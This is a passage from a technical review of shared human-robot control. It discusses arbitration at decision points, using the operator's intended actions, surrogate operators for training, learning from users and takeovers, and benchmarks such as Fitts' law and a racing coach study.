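A controller can also learn what the operator wants by letting them steer briefly. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) gives the operator more control at *decision points*, where the robot could reasonably go more than one way, and gives the robot more control elsewhere.

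Their controller has a separate *sub-policy* for each possible goal, which proposes a direction for the robot's hand. It turns each proposal into a bell-shaped curve around a circle, called a von Mises distribution:

$$f(x) = \frac{e^{\kappa\cos(x-\mu)}}{2\pi I_0(\kappa)}$$

where μ is the proposed direction, κ is larger the more likely the goal seems, and I₀(κ) scales the total probability to 1. The controller then adds up the curves, weighted by the probability of each goal. One peak in the sum means that the sub-policies agree, or that one of them dominates. Several peaks mean a decision point.

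For two equally likely goals whose directions lie an angle δ to either side of straight ahead, the sum has two peaks if

$$\kappa > \frac{\cos\delta}{\sin^2\delta}$$

With the cup and the bottle 30 degrees to either side, a κ above 3.5 is enough. If they were only 5 degrees to either side, κ would have to exceed 131. In that case the controller would normally keep helping.

Unlike the entropy of the goal belief, this test therefore accounts for where the objects are. But it can miss a choice of route. If the sub-policies for both objects pass an obstacle on the left, the controller finds no disagreement, even if the operator wants to pass on the right.

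Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice train a network by reinforcement learning to choose the robot's action, instead of using a fixed rule to switch control at a decision point. The network loses reward for departing from the operator's command at a decision point, and elsewhere for departing from the sub-policy for the operator's true goal, which the training program looks up once the attempt is over. It also loses 10 points for hitting an obstacle and gains 10 for reaching the goal.

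They tested the network on a simulated robot arm that had to reach around an obstacle and grasp an object. Three types of program took the operator's place. One added random noise to good commands, one headed straight for the goal regardless of the obstacle, and one misjudged where the goal was. The table shows successes and collisions in 15 attempts each.

| Simulated operator | Success alone | Success with controller | Collisions alone | Collisions with controller |
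|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly noisy | 14 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Very noisy | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads straight for the goal | 11 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Misjudges the goal | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The controller never reduced the number of successes, and it helped most when the operator misjudged the goal. But with so few attempts, even the increase from three successes to eight could be chance. A comparison with a second network is better evidence for the method. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice trained this network without the reward for following the operator or the sub-policy, and it succeeded less often than the full version with every operator, 40 times in 60 overall compared with 49.

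When the simulated operator headed straight for the goal, the network also behaved as intended. It stayed closer to the operator's commands before the obstacle and before the choice of object, and closer to the sub-policy in between and during the grasp.

When the controller hands over control, the operator doesn't have to put a choice into words but does have to be ready at the right moment. The programs that stood in for operators always had a command ready. A person who had stopped paying attention might give a poor one just when the controller relied on it most. The paper by Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice lists the lack of tests with people as a limitation.

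### What an intended action reveals

The controller learns what the operator has decided through a question or a handover. The decision may also contain information about the world that the controller's sensors missed.

Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. One side is covered in broken glass that the car's sensors can't detect, and it is equally likely to be either side. The driver usually sees the glass and means to take the clear side 90% of the time, but steers well enough to pass safely only 80% of the time. The controller steers well enough 99% of the time.

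| Who chooses the side | Who steers | Safe passes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% |
| Controller | Controller | 0.50 × 0.99 = 49.5% |
| Driver | Controller | 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1% |

The autonomous controller does better when it takes the driver's intended action as an input. Without that input, it has no information about which side is clear, and more training in steering would hardly help.

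Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, show that an intended action can be useful to know even when it is a bad one. In their example, a casino has pairs of slot machines, and a player who arrives at one can stay or switch to the other. Sober players tend to stay at quiet machines and leave blinking ones, and drunk players do the opposite. The casino knows this and sets the odds against whatever the player is inclined to do.

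| Player and machine | Inclination | Chance of winning if they follow it | Chance if they do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, quiet | Stay | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Switch | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, quiet | Switch | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | Stay | 20% | 40% |

All four situations are equally common. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. An inspector who assigns machines by coin toss finds a win rate of 30%. A program that always stays or always switches also wins 30% of the time. It can't improve however long it learns, because both choices have the same average. Players who do the opposite of what they intended win 45% of the time.

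The program doesn't need data on whether the player is drunk or the machine is blinking, because the intended action captures everything about them that matters for the decision. Doing the opposite of the intended action is best in every row, so a program given both facts would also win 45% of the time.

Formally, the program should choose the action x with the highest expected result among the occasions when the person intended x′:

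$$\underset{x}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{x} \mid \text{intended } x'\,\big]$$

where Y_x is the result of taking action x. Recordings of people acting on their intentions show what happens when x and x′ are the same, but not what would have happened otherwise. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore have the program record each intended action just before the person carries it out, execute a random one instead, and compare the results separately for each intention. That is harmless with small bets, but nobody should try it with a car in traffic.

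The best policy that takes the operator's intended action as an input is never worse than the best policy without it, in single decisions or in sequences, because a policy can always ignore an input. The two policies perform equally well if nothing hidden from the controller affects both the operator's choice and the result.

An operator's input can add nothing even when the operator knows something useful. Suppose a driver identifies the clear side correctly 90% of the time, a new sensor does so 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the sensor is more likely to be right, so the controller should always follow it. The driver's intention becomes useful again if the car can detect when its sensor is unreliable, for example in fog. The case for keeping an operator's input therefore depends on what the controller's sensors miss, and better sensors could weaken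 that case.

The theorem also assumes that people form their intentions the same way once the controller starts using those intentions. This is fair when the controller does what the driver intended, but much less plausible when it does the opposite, because a driver who notices that the car turns right whenever they steer left will soon start steering right.

### How often to consult the operator

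If the controller reads the operator's intention at every step, the operator can never stop paying attention. Bareinboim and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance. They let the controller switch between using the operator's intended action and ignoring it, and limit how often it may use that action. For example, a car might use its driver's intended action for at most 10% of the expected driving time.

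They test this on a simulated shop whose controller decides when to reorder stock. By their probabilities, the best policy earns 0.90 points per step if it reads the manager's intended decision every time, and 0.82 if it sees only the stock level. Reading the intention on a random 10% of steps gives

$$0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.82 = 0.828$$

which is hardly an improvement. In this shop, the manager's hidden knowledge is equally useful at every step. On a road where the driver knows something extra only at a few junctions, 10% could be enough, provided that the controller consults the driver at those junctions.

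But the controller has to choose those moments from what it can observe. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) has the same difficulty with treatment decisions. Its method allows that people may have used information missing from the recorded data, and learns which cases to pass to a person. But the probability of passing on a case still depends only on the recorded data, so two cases with the same data get the same probability, even if a person would notice something important in one of them.

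The entropy and utility rules and the search for disagreeing sub-policies share this problem. If a car's sensors miss the broken glass, it may calculate a high probability that its path is clear, and then none of these methods would prompt it to consult the driver. Most of the minimal-correction and goal-inference controllers avoid the problem by reading the operator's command at every step, but this works only while the operator is giving one. In the tests of SAPS on rearranged household tasks, operators gave no input on most steps, and the pretrained policy could not distinguish operators who approved of its actions from those who had stopped watching.

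## How the training operator limits what the controller can master

A controller that learns by trial and error usually needs more practice than people would sit through, so engineers often train it with a surrogate operator. They disagree about how lifelike the surrogate has to be.

Schaff and Walter's lunar lander experiment is good evidence that a crude surrogate operator can be enough to train a controller. With the controller's help, the surrogates that imitated novices almost never landed, but real people usually did. The surrogates could fly badly as long as they got into the kinds of trouble that people get into, so that the controller could practise getting out of them.

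Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, take a different view of robots that people use every day. They argue that someone will eventually want to do a task the designers didn't expect, such as opening a particular fridge, and that the robot then has to learn from that person. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a lander has to stay upright whoever is flying it, whereas the right way to open a fridge depends on the fridge and to some extent on the person.

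### Why recordings of unaided people are not enough

One way to build a surrogate operator is to record people at work and train a network to imitate them. The recordings only cover situations that people reach on their own, and a controller that helps them will lead them into others.

For example, an operator moving a peg towards a hole might travel at 1 centimetre per second when the peg is 2 centimetres away, at 4 when it is 6 centimetres away, and at 5 when it is 10 centimetres away. During training, the controller pushes the peg to 20 centimetres from the hole. A parabola through the three recorded points predicts that the operator will move away from the hole at 1.25 centimetres per second. The controller would then practise with a modelled operator that behaves unlike any real person, and might learn to work against it.

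Imitation networks are more complicated than parabolas but can fail in the same way. More recordings of unaided people would help only if they included the situations that the controller creates.

Nor can such recordings show how people adapt to help, for example by pushing faster once the controller keeps the peg steady.

### Noise and delay

Noisy and laggy surrogates avoid the problem by starting with a competent program and degrading its commands. Sha and colleagues use a laggy surrogate that repeats its previous command with probability 0.8, so each command lasts five steps on average, or a third of a second at their robot's rate of 15 commands a second. Their noisy surrogate adds random disturbances that rise and fade.

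Such surrogates are easy to adjust, and they usually keep heading for the goal wherever the controller takes them. However, someone first has to build a competent program. Sha and colleagues point out that once a program can do the task alone, the human operator is often no longer the main limit on the robot's performance.

Many human errors also don't cancel out the way random errors tend to. A person who misjudges depth on a camera image may miss on the same side every time. A controller trained with random noise could learn to smooth the commands, which wouldn't correct a steady error.

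### Five minutes of teleoperation

Sha and colleagues built their own surrogate from less than five minutes of recordings per task (at most 4,500 commands). It uses a *nearest-neighbour* method, which finds the recorded moments when the gripper's position, angle and opening were closest to their current values. It picks one of these moments at random, favouring the closest, and plays back the next 5 to 15 commands. In the peg example, it would respond to a distance of 20 centimetres with the command recorded at 10, which is at least a command that a person gave.

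The surrogate plays back several recorded commands in a row so that it doesn't switch between recordings at every step. Random disturbances, similar to those of the noisy surrogate, add situations missing from the recordings. The recordings can include failed attempts because the surrogate is supposed to need help.

The controller then trains with this surrogate in simulation and learns a correction to add to each command. It earns 30 points for completing the task and loses 50 for failing, with smaller penalties for tilting the gripper, pressing too hard and making large corrections. The researchers vary the simulated robot's settings and the measured positions of objects so that the controller can work on a real arm without further training.

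They tested it on three assembly tasks with less than a millimetre of clearance: meshing gears, threading a nut and inserting a peg. They also trained the same type of controller with an imitation network as its partner. The table shows average progress with five surrogates, each over 1,000 simulated trials, on the two tasks where the controllers differed most.

| Surrogate in the test | Peg, no help | Peg, imitation-trained controller | Peg, neighbour-trained controller | Nut, no help | Nut, imitation-trained controller | Nut, neighbour-trained controller |
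|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 94% | 44% | 92% | 49% | 0% | 65% |
| Noisy | 91% | 44% | 92% | 24% | 0% | 69% |
| Expert | 99% | 44% | 93% | 61% | 0% | 74% |
| Imitation | 71% | 40% | 83% | 3% | 0% | 21% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 85% | 46% | 99% | 16% | 2% | 81% |

The imitation-trained controller made every surrogate worse at both tasks, including the one it had trained with. Sha and colleagues suggest that this partner made errors whenever the controller tried something new, so the controller rarely came near a success and learned to collect the smaller rewards instead. The neighbour-trained controller helped all five surrogates on the nut task, but on the peg task it hindered the laggy surrogate slightly and the expert clearly.

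A trial can score high on "progress" and still fail. On the peg task, progress falls from 100% at the goal to zero at 15 centimetres away, but success requires an error below 2.5 millimetres, which corresponds to progress above 98.3%. An average of 92% could mean that most trials succeeded and a few went badly wrong, or that nearly all of them just missed.

The comparison also leaves out residual controllers trained with the laggy or noisy surrogates, which appear only in the tests. The results therefore show that five minutes of recordings work better with a nearest-neighbour surrogate than with an imitation network, but not that either is better than adding noise to a competent program. The researchers made the laggy and noisy surrogates from the expert in the table, which learned from 2,000 successful attempts made with the neighbour-trained controller. That may have given this controller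 an unfair advantage in the tests.

Tests with people on the real arm support the method more directly. Twelve novices meshed gears faster and more successfully with the neighbour-trained controller than with the imitation-trained one. Four experienced operators threaded nuts, and the controller's help raised their success rate by up to 30%. On the peg task, the controller learned to hold the gripper steady above the peg and let the operator decide when to grasp it.

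Sha and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people behave the same way with help as without it. A nearest-neighbour surrogate can't respond to a good controller by pushing faster, as a person might. They suggest updating the surrogate as people adapt.

### A partner that learns too

One way to drop this assumption is to let the surrogate learn alongside the controller. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, compared a surrogate that learns this way with a much simpler one that never changes. The operator and the robot both push on a simulated surgical tool, which moves according to the sum of their forces. The tool must follow a straight path, go around a ball blocking it, and return to the path.

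The fixed surrogate is a virtual spring and damper that pulls the tool towards a point up to 4 centimetres further along the path. It doesn't account for the ball, so the robot has to steer around it. The learning surrogate is a neural network that starts untrained and receives the same reward as the robot.

The researchers trained robots with both partners, using three learning methods. Two of these, MADDPG and rMAPPO, subtract points for going too close to the ball. The third, the epigraph method, treats avoiding the ball as a constraint. They then froze the robots' policies and had two people replace the surrogate, using a stylus. Each person made five attempts with each of the six robots.

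| Learning method | Training partner | Attempts completed | Average time (s) | Time touching the ball | Time pushing against the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 9.2 | 1.9% | 59% |
| MADDPG | Learning | 9 of 10 | 13.1 | 0% | 90% |
| rMAPPO | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 10.4 | 2.1% | 69% |
| rMAPPO | Learning | 7 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Epigraph | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 9.1 | 0% | 26% |
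| Epigraph | Learning | 10 of 10 | 11.1 | 0% | 94% |

People finished faster with the robots that had trained with the fixed partner, whichever learning method the researchers used. A likely reason is that two programs that learn together can settle on habits that work only with each other. For instance, they might steady the tool by pulling it in opposite directions, a habit that a person who takes over from one of them has never learned.

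With MADDPG and rMAPPO, though, the faster robots also touched the ball more. This difference may be chance, because contact rates varied widely between attempts. The difference in completed attempts (30 of 30 against 26 of 30) may also be chance. An attempt counted as completed even if the tool had hit something, and such a collision would matter a great deal in an operating theatre.

The test may also have favoured the robots trained with the fixed surrogate. The stylus doesn't measure how hard a person pushes, so Zhang and colleagues calculate the operator's force as if a spring and damper connected the stylus to the tool. The fixed surrogate uses the same kind of formula with less stiff settings, so those robots had already trained with a similar partner.

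The formula inflates the last column too. If the robot pushes the tool away from the stylus, the virtual spring pulls it back, and this counts as opposition even if the person's hand is still. The comparison between the six robots is still informative because they all used the same connection. But the 99.7% doesn't mean people were resisting the robot almost all the time.

One result from the simulations is more encouraging for crude surrogates. On the same task, the robots with learning partners always ran out of time before reaching the goal. When people replaced the partners, robots trained this way reached it in 26 of 30 attempts. The people evidently made up for what the training partners couldn't do.

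These results are preliminary because the study had only two operators, and the researchers had also used those operators' movements to set up the stylus. Zhang and colleagues present the work as a feasibility study and conclude that coordination learned with an artificial partner may not carry over to a person.

### Learning from the person who uses it

SARI, a system built by Jonnavittula and colleagues, learns from its user instead of a surrogate. It relies on people repeating the same everyday tasks. The first few times someone uses the robot arm to open the fridge, for example, they steer it the whole way. The robot records their commands and trains three networks on them.

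The first network recognizes the task from what the operator has done so far. The second predicts the operator's next command. The third, trained to tell real recordings from distorted copies, estimates how familiar the operator's behaviour is. The robot blends the predicted command with the operator's actual command, giving the prediction a weight, β, equal to the estimated familiarity. In an unfamiliar task, β falls towards zero and the operator regains control. The robot adds each new session to its data and retrains between sessions, so nobody has to specify the tasks.

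The first network receives only the operator's commands and the robot's positions, not the controller's help. Otherwise the robot might move towards the fridge, treat its own movement as evidence that the operator wants the fridge, and become more and more certain of that goal.

Returning control is hardest when a new goal is close to an old one. Jonnavittula and colleagues derive a limit on how far from the new goal g* the arm can end up after it has learned an old goal g. With σ_D for the unsteadiness of the operator's earlier commands, σ_H for that of the current ones, and β_max for the largest share the robot may take, the limit is

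$$\begin{cases} \beta_{\max}\,|g^{*}-g| & \text{if } \mathbb{E}[\beta] \geq \beta_{\max} \\[4pt] \mathbb{E}[\beta]\,\dfrac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_H^2}\,|g^{*}-g| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table applies their formula for β to one-dimensional movement, with both kinds of unsteadiness set to 0.1 metres and no cap on the robot's share (β_max = 1).

| Distance between the old and new goals | Limit on the final error |
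|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 30 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 40 cm | 1.0 cm |

In the first two rows, the limit guarantees nothing because the arm may finish at the old goal. By 40 centimetres, the operator's commands differ enough from the old ones for the robot to yield control to the operator. An unsteady hand helps here because unusual commands are easier to distinguish from the old ones.

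The exact numbers are unreliable because the formula uses a probability density as the robot's share of control, and a density depends on the unit of length. In centimetres, it would be a hundred times smaller and the robot would hardly help. The actual system scales β to lie between 0 and 1. The general pattern still seems right, since the arm's error in simulation was close to the limit for distant goals and below it for nearby ones.

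Ten people tried SARI on a real robot arm. For two goals the robot already had recordings of, they steered about as little as with Dragan and Srinivasa's goal inference, which had the goals on its list. They then taught it two new tasks, reaching a cup and opening a drawer. After six repetitions, they spent significantly less of their time steering towards the drawer than without help. The robot could still assist with the earlier tasks.

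Goal inference couldn't help with the drawer because the drawer was not on its list of possible goals. The researchers left goal inference out of the rest of the study, so on the new tasks they compared SARI only with unaided steering.

How many tasks one robot can learn this way depends on the tasks. In simulation, accuracy held roughly steady as the number of goals rose to 20. With skills such as stabbing fruit and pushing a bowl, performance fell as the number of skills rose to eight, because different skills took the arm through the same positions and the robot confused one skill with another.

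SARI can't help with a task the first time a user does it, and people may never repeat a rare task often enough for it to learn. It also copies how its user does things, so it can save them effort but can't find a better method.

### Takeovers as training data

Trial and error can find a better method, and an operator can still guide it. In *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), a real robot arm started with 20 demonstrations and practised inserting an industrial connector with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. The operator could steer the robot at any time by holding down a button. The learning algorithm drew half of its examples from the demonstrations and half from the practice.

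Takeovers avoid the main weakness of recordings of unaided people because they happen in situations the controller has created. They also give the robot more successes to learn from. The robot was rewarded only when the connector went in. Random attempts seldom achieve this, much as the learner in Combination-lock never found the right sequence, but the operator can steer the connector into place.

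Operators can also cause a failure on purpose so that the robot practises recovering from it. According to Stranghöner and colleagues, the robot learned faster when operators made short, specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

Each version in the table trained for three hours and then made 20 attempts alone.

| Version | Success | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 3.5 |
| Without takeovers | 45% | 7.5 |
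| Without takeovers or demonstrations | 35% | 7.9 |
| Imitating the operator instead of trial and error | 80% | 7.4 |
| Without pre-programmed steps | 65% | 7.4 |
| Expert operator | 100% | 4.5 |

Of the two kinds of human input, takeovers made the larger difference. Pre-programmed steps also mattered, because engineers had scripted the approach and the final push. The robot only had to learn the fine alignment in between, in three directions of movement instead of six.

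The version that only imitated the operator improved quickly, then stopped improving near the operator's level. Operators tended to align the connector in one direction at a time. The full method learned to adjust it in several directions at once, which is probably how it became faster than the expert. An operator's habits therefore don't have to limit the controller, as long as it can also learn from the results of its own attempts.

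The comparison uses two training runs per version. The robot worked alone in the final test, so the 100% doesn't show how well it would cooperate with an operator who stayed involved. Stranghöner and colleagues see the amount of supervision as the main remaining problem. Someone has to watch the robot for hours and take over skilfully. Many people need an assistive robot because they can't steer well, so they couldn't provide this supervision themselves.

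A controller that already helps the operator can also improve the training data. Sha and colleagues trained robots to mesh gears on their own, using recordings of people who had worked either with or without their controller. Both sets had the same number of successful recordings. The robot trained on the assisted recordings inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts, and the other robot never succeeded. The assisted movements were more consistent and had fewer abrupt corrections, so they were easier to imitate.

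### Telling the operator's learning from the controller's

Sha and colleagues propose updating a surrogate as people adapt, but this requires measuring how they adapt, which is difficult while the controller is changing too. Waggoner (2026) makes this point in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* about an experiment by Madduri and colleagues, in which people moved a cursor with signals from their muscles while a program adjusted how it translated the signals into movement.

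The experimenters estimated each person's response in successive periods by fitting a straight line. In one dimension, with x for the cursor's error and u for the person's response, the estimate is

$$\hat{E} = \frac{\sum u x}{\sum x^2}$$

and the experimenters took changes in it as signs that the person was adapting.

But the estimate can change even when the person keeps following the same rule. Suppose a person's response always equals the error, up to a maximum of 1. Early on, the errors are 1 and 2, the responses are 1 and 1, and the estimate is 0.6. After the program improves, the errors shrink to 0.5 and 1, and the responses are 0.5 and 1. The estimate rises to 1.0, so the person seems to have become more responsive.

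Conversely, different responses can give the same estimate. For errors of 1 and 2, responses of 1 and 2 give an estimate of 1.0, and so do responses of 1.4 and 1.8. Waggoner proves more generally that different ways of responding can produce exactly the same series of estimates.

The theorem's proof relies on responses that vary within a period, or on errors that leave some directions almost untested. Both are common with real people, but the theorem doesn't show how much they distort a given experiment. If people respond linearly and in the same way throughout each period, and the errors vary enough in every direction, the fit recovers their response exactly.

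The estimate may be good enough for running the existing controller, because it describes how the person and the program behave together. But a surrogate must predict what people would do with a controller that doesn't exist yet, which is harder. A designer who trusted the estimate of 1.0 would build a surrogate that responds to an error of 2 with a force of 2, when the real person would still apply no more than 1.

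Waggoner sees this as a flaw in the experiment that researchers could fix, for example by adding small random changes to the program's translation. Since these changes don't depend on the person, they help separate the person's response from the program's effects. They would be harmless with a cursor on a screen, but hard to justify during surgery.

### When the controller trusts the wrong signal

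A controller can also start with an assumption about the operator and never check it. Falcone (2026) studies this in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, using a simulation of devices such as artificial hands and remote-controlled arms. The controller adjusts how the device gives feedback, rather than steering it, so that operators come to experience the device as part of their body, which Falcone calls embodiment.

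Some of the simulated operators rely mainly on sight and others mainly on their sense of where their limbs are, and each group needs a different kind of feedback. The controller can't observe which group an operator belongs to, so it infers this from task results, pupil size and eye movements, above all how far the eyes run ahead of the hand.

On a scale from 0 to 2, average embodiment was 0.76 with the best fixed setting and 1.66 with the controller. A controller with perfect knowledge of the operator would have scored only 0.02 higher. The benefit disappeared when Falcone replayed one operator's adjustments to another, so it came from responding to each operator rather than simply from varying the settings.

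The controller failed when it trusted a signal that carried no information about the operator, unless it had first completed a short calibration. The model's probabilities may explain why a wrong guess lowers performance so much. An operator who relies entirely on sight reaches a long-run average of about 1.87 with visual feedback, 0.15 with mixed feedback, and almost zero with feedback aimed at the other sense. If the controller picked one of the three at random for each operator and never switched, the average would be about 0.71, slightly worse than never adapting.

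These operators are programs, and most of them use the controller's model of how people behave, with different settings. Real people could differ from that model in ways nobody has simulated. Falcone therefore wants studies with people to test first whether eye movements reveal which sense someone relies on, and whether any signal can distinguish embodiment from effort, since pupils, for example, also widen when a task is hard.

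## Whether benchmark success carries over to people

Researchers disagree about how much a high success rate should count. The case for giving it a lot of weight is that someone who can't lift a cup wants above all for the robot to bring it. Many systems also rest on the assumption that users will want more help as long as it improves performance.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, dispute that assumption. They cite a three-week study that compared steering a robot arm with letting it work alone, among people with spinal cord injuries. Full autonomy took much less effort, but participants were more satisfied with steering. In another study they cite, people who could choose how the system divided control did not pick the best-performing setting, even after trying it.

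Collier and colleagues had 24 people steer a real robot arm towards objects while the robot's share of the command varied from 0 to 100%. As the robot's share increased, performance improved, but people's sense of agency (the feeling that their own actions cause what happens) declined.

However, performance here meant the length of the arm's path, and the robot always headed straight for a goal it already had, so giving it more control shortens the path almost automatically. The trade-off may also be weaker in other tasks. McMahan and colleagues' participants landed far more often with IDA than alone, yet rated their influence over the lander about equally high in both cases.

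A third possible measure is what people can still do without help. Success rates can also mislead when people change their habits. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that makes good coffee but terrible tea, so its user chooses coffee more often. The robot's success rate would rise, although the user might have preferred tea.

### How researchers evaluate their systems

Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 (about a fifth) had fewer than two participants, usually because the researchers ran no user study or only an informal one. But their chart of participant numbers shows 63 papers in the lowest group, so the true share may be closer to a third.

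The larger studies had a median of ten participants. When ten people each try two methods, a standard paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about as large as its standard deviation across people. Such a study can easily miss a moderate loss of control or skill. Some small studies recruited specialists such as surgeons, who are hard to find in large numbers.

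The most common evaluation tool was the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on workload. Researchers also often measured tracking error, effort, success and completion time. Sense of agency and retained skill were not among the common measures. Most experiments took less than an hour, which is too short to show whether people gradually lose a skill or change their habits.

Hagenow and colleagues sort the papers by their main benefit to the person:

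- 111 improve the quality of the person's input.
- 43 reduce the amount of input.
- 31 free some of the person's time.
- 10 let one person get more done, for example by supervising several robots.

One proposal is to benchmark each benefit separately. This makes sense because a system that saves the operator effort can be useful without raising the success rate.

### What each test bed can show

| Test bed | Operator | Is the goal hidden? | What counts as success |
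|---|---|---|---|
| Small automata | A program | There is no goal beyond agreement, but the operator's state is hidden | The operator's side can take the controller's action |
| Lunar Lander | Programs, people or both | In some versions, only the operator can see the landing site | Landing at the right site, crossing a line or earning a high reward |
| Manipulation suites | Programs or people, sometimes only a few experts | Sometimes; a pretrained policy often receives the goal as an instruction | Putting an object in the right place within a time limit |
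| Driving simulators | Programs or people | The route is usually known, but the driver's next manoeuvre may not be | Finishing the route quickly, without collisions or leaving the road |

The automata are small enough for researchers to trace a failure to a single step, which makes them useful for finding out why a controller fails to learn. But an automaton doesn't get tired, adapt to assistance or mind being overruled, so these tests provide no evidence about a person's effort, sense of control or skill.

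Studies use different versions of Lunar Lander, so an improvement in one can't be compared with an improvement in another. People flying without help succeeded on 1.8% of attempts in Yoneda and colleagues' version, 14.0% in McMahan and colleagues' and 38.5% in Broad and colleagues'. Even within one version, one measure can improve much more than another. Avraham and Mirsky's adviser, for example, eliminated the failures but left the reward almost unchanged.

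Manipulation suites are closer to household work, but the results depend heavily on the operator. In *SAPS*, operators with expert skills succeeded on 98.8% of attempts without assistance across ten tasks from LIBERO-PRO. When 14 people from the local community tried two LIBERO-PRO tasks without assistance, they succeeded on only 44.0% of attempts. Shared control could therefore raise the success rate much more for these participants than for the experts, who had almost no room to improve.

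The time limit may explain part of this gap. The 14 participants had 30 seconds per attempt, while the experts had averaged 46 seconds when working alone. A tighter limit makes unaided people look worse and a fast policy look more helpful.

Driving simulators let researchers study dangerous mistakes safely and compare driving with and without help on the same road. But a driver in a simulator may not feel the forces of a real car, and nobody gets hurt in a crash.

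### A benchmark based on Fitts' law

A common scale of difficulty would make different tests easier to compare. Fitts' law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, provides one for reaching movements. It predicts the movement time MT from an *index of difficulty*, ID:

$$MT = a + b \cdot ID, \qquad ID = \log_2\left(\frac{A}{W} + 1\right)$$

where A is the distance to the target, W is its width, and researchers estimate a and b from data.

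Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, applied this to shared control. Their easiest targets were 2 centimetres wide and 11.8 centimetres apart, which gives

$$\log_2\left(\frac{11.8}{2} + 1\right) = \log_2 6.9 \approx 2.79 \text{ bits}$$

Halving the width or doubling the distance raises the index to 3.68 bits, and doing both raises it to 4.62.

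Twenty-four people used a handheld device to steer a real robot arm around rings of nine targets. The arm followed a blend of their commands and those of a controller that steered straight to the next target, with the controller's share set to 0%, 40% or 80%. Everyone practised and then completed all 12 combinations of ring and share.

Pan and colleagues fitted an equation that includes the controller's share, γ:

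$$MT = -0.28 + 0.54\,ID - 0.08\,\gamma - 0.18\,\gamma\,ID$$

It predicts these times in seconds:

| Index of difficulty | No help | 40% share | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.79 | 1.23 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 3.68 | 1.71 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| 4.62 | 2.22 | 1.85 | 1.49 |

Help saves more time on harder targets. A share of 80% saves 0.73 seconds on the hardest ring and 0.47 on the easiest.

Workload also fell as the robot's share rose. However, on all but the easiest ring, participants reported no significant further reduction between 40% and 80%, although they kept getting faster. Someone choosing a setting on speed alone would pick 80%, even though most of the reduction in workload came by 40%. Trust in the robot kept rising with its share, though participants trusted the 80% controller less on harder rings.

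Pan and colleagues suggest that difficulty could serve as a real-time estimate of workload, which is hard to measure while someone is working. Their results count against this, because participants reported the same workload on all four rings when the share was 40%.

The two middle rings show another problem with the equation. One has small targets close together and the other has larger targets further apart, so they have the same index and the equation predicts the same time for both. People took about equally long on both without help, but their times differed significantly with it.

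The controller's speed probably explains this. It moved at about 20 centimetres per second regardless of the target's width, so it needed 0.6 seconds for the shorter distance and 1.2 for the longer one. Once such a controller does part of the work, a small target nearby is no longer equivalent to a large one further away. A benchmark for shared control should therefore report distance and width separately.

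The test also left out hidden goals, because the controller always had the right target. Pan and colleagues want further tests with robots that make mistakes and with other ways of sharing control.

Work from 2026 has adopted Fitts' law more than questioned it. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues and recommends the law as a benchmark for how natural and usable assisted teleoperation is. It also notes that people make easy reaches largely without visual correction but guide difficult ones by sight, so the law's single straight line may not fit both.

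*Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation* (2026) fits Fitts's law separately with and without a robot's help. With help, the predicted time for one movement fell from 1.30 to 0.70 seconds. But the data came from a single participant, and difficulty ranged only from 2.31 to 2.57 bits, which is too narrow to show reliably how the effect of help changes with difficulty.

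### Whether help can teach a skill

Faster movement with help doesn't show what a person can do once the help stops. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh et al., 2025) tested whether a controller could teach people to race a car. Its method, Z-COACH, uses the *zone of proximal development*, a term from educational psychology for what learners can do with help but not yet alone.

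Z-COACH compares a person's driving with and without help. For each skill z, it calculates

$$\text{zpd}(z) = \sum_i p_{z,i}\,\big(\text{score with help}_i - \text{score alone}_i\big)$$

where i runs over sections of the track and p is the probability that a section requires that skill. It then selects the skill with the highest total.

Suppose a learner scores 30 out of 100 on sections that require braking and 40 on those that require the throttle. With help, the scores rise to 35 and 70. Braking is the weaker skill, but the learner gains much more from help with the throttle, so Z-COACH selects the throttle.

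Fifty people, mostly university students, drove a simulated California racetrack with a steering wheel and pedals. None had driven on a racetrack before. With the first 20, the researchers tested how much help to give while assessing a learner. When the computer supplied 80% of each command, Z-COACH chose the same skill as a professional coach more than 90% of the time. A 5% share worked less well.

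The other 30 drove two laps alone, two with the 80% help and one more alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to five minutes of practice, either alone or with coaching. During coaching, the learner fully controlled whichever of the steering, brake or throttle Z-COACH had selected, while the computer supplied 80% of the other two. Everyone finished with three laps alone.

| Change from the first laps to the last | Practice alone | Z-COACH |
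|---|---|---|
| Laps completed within three minutes (percentage points) | +7 | +28 |
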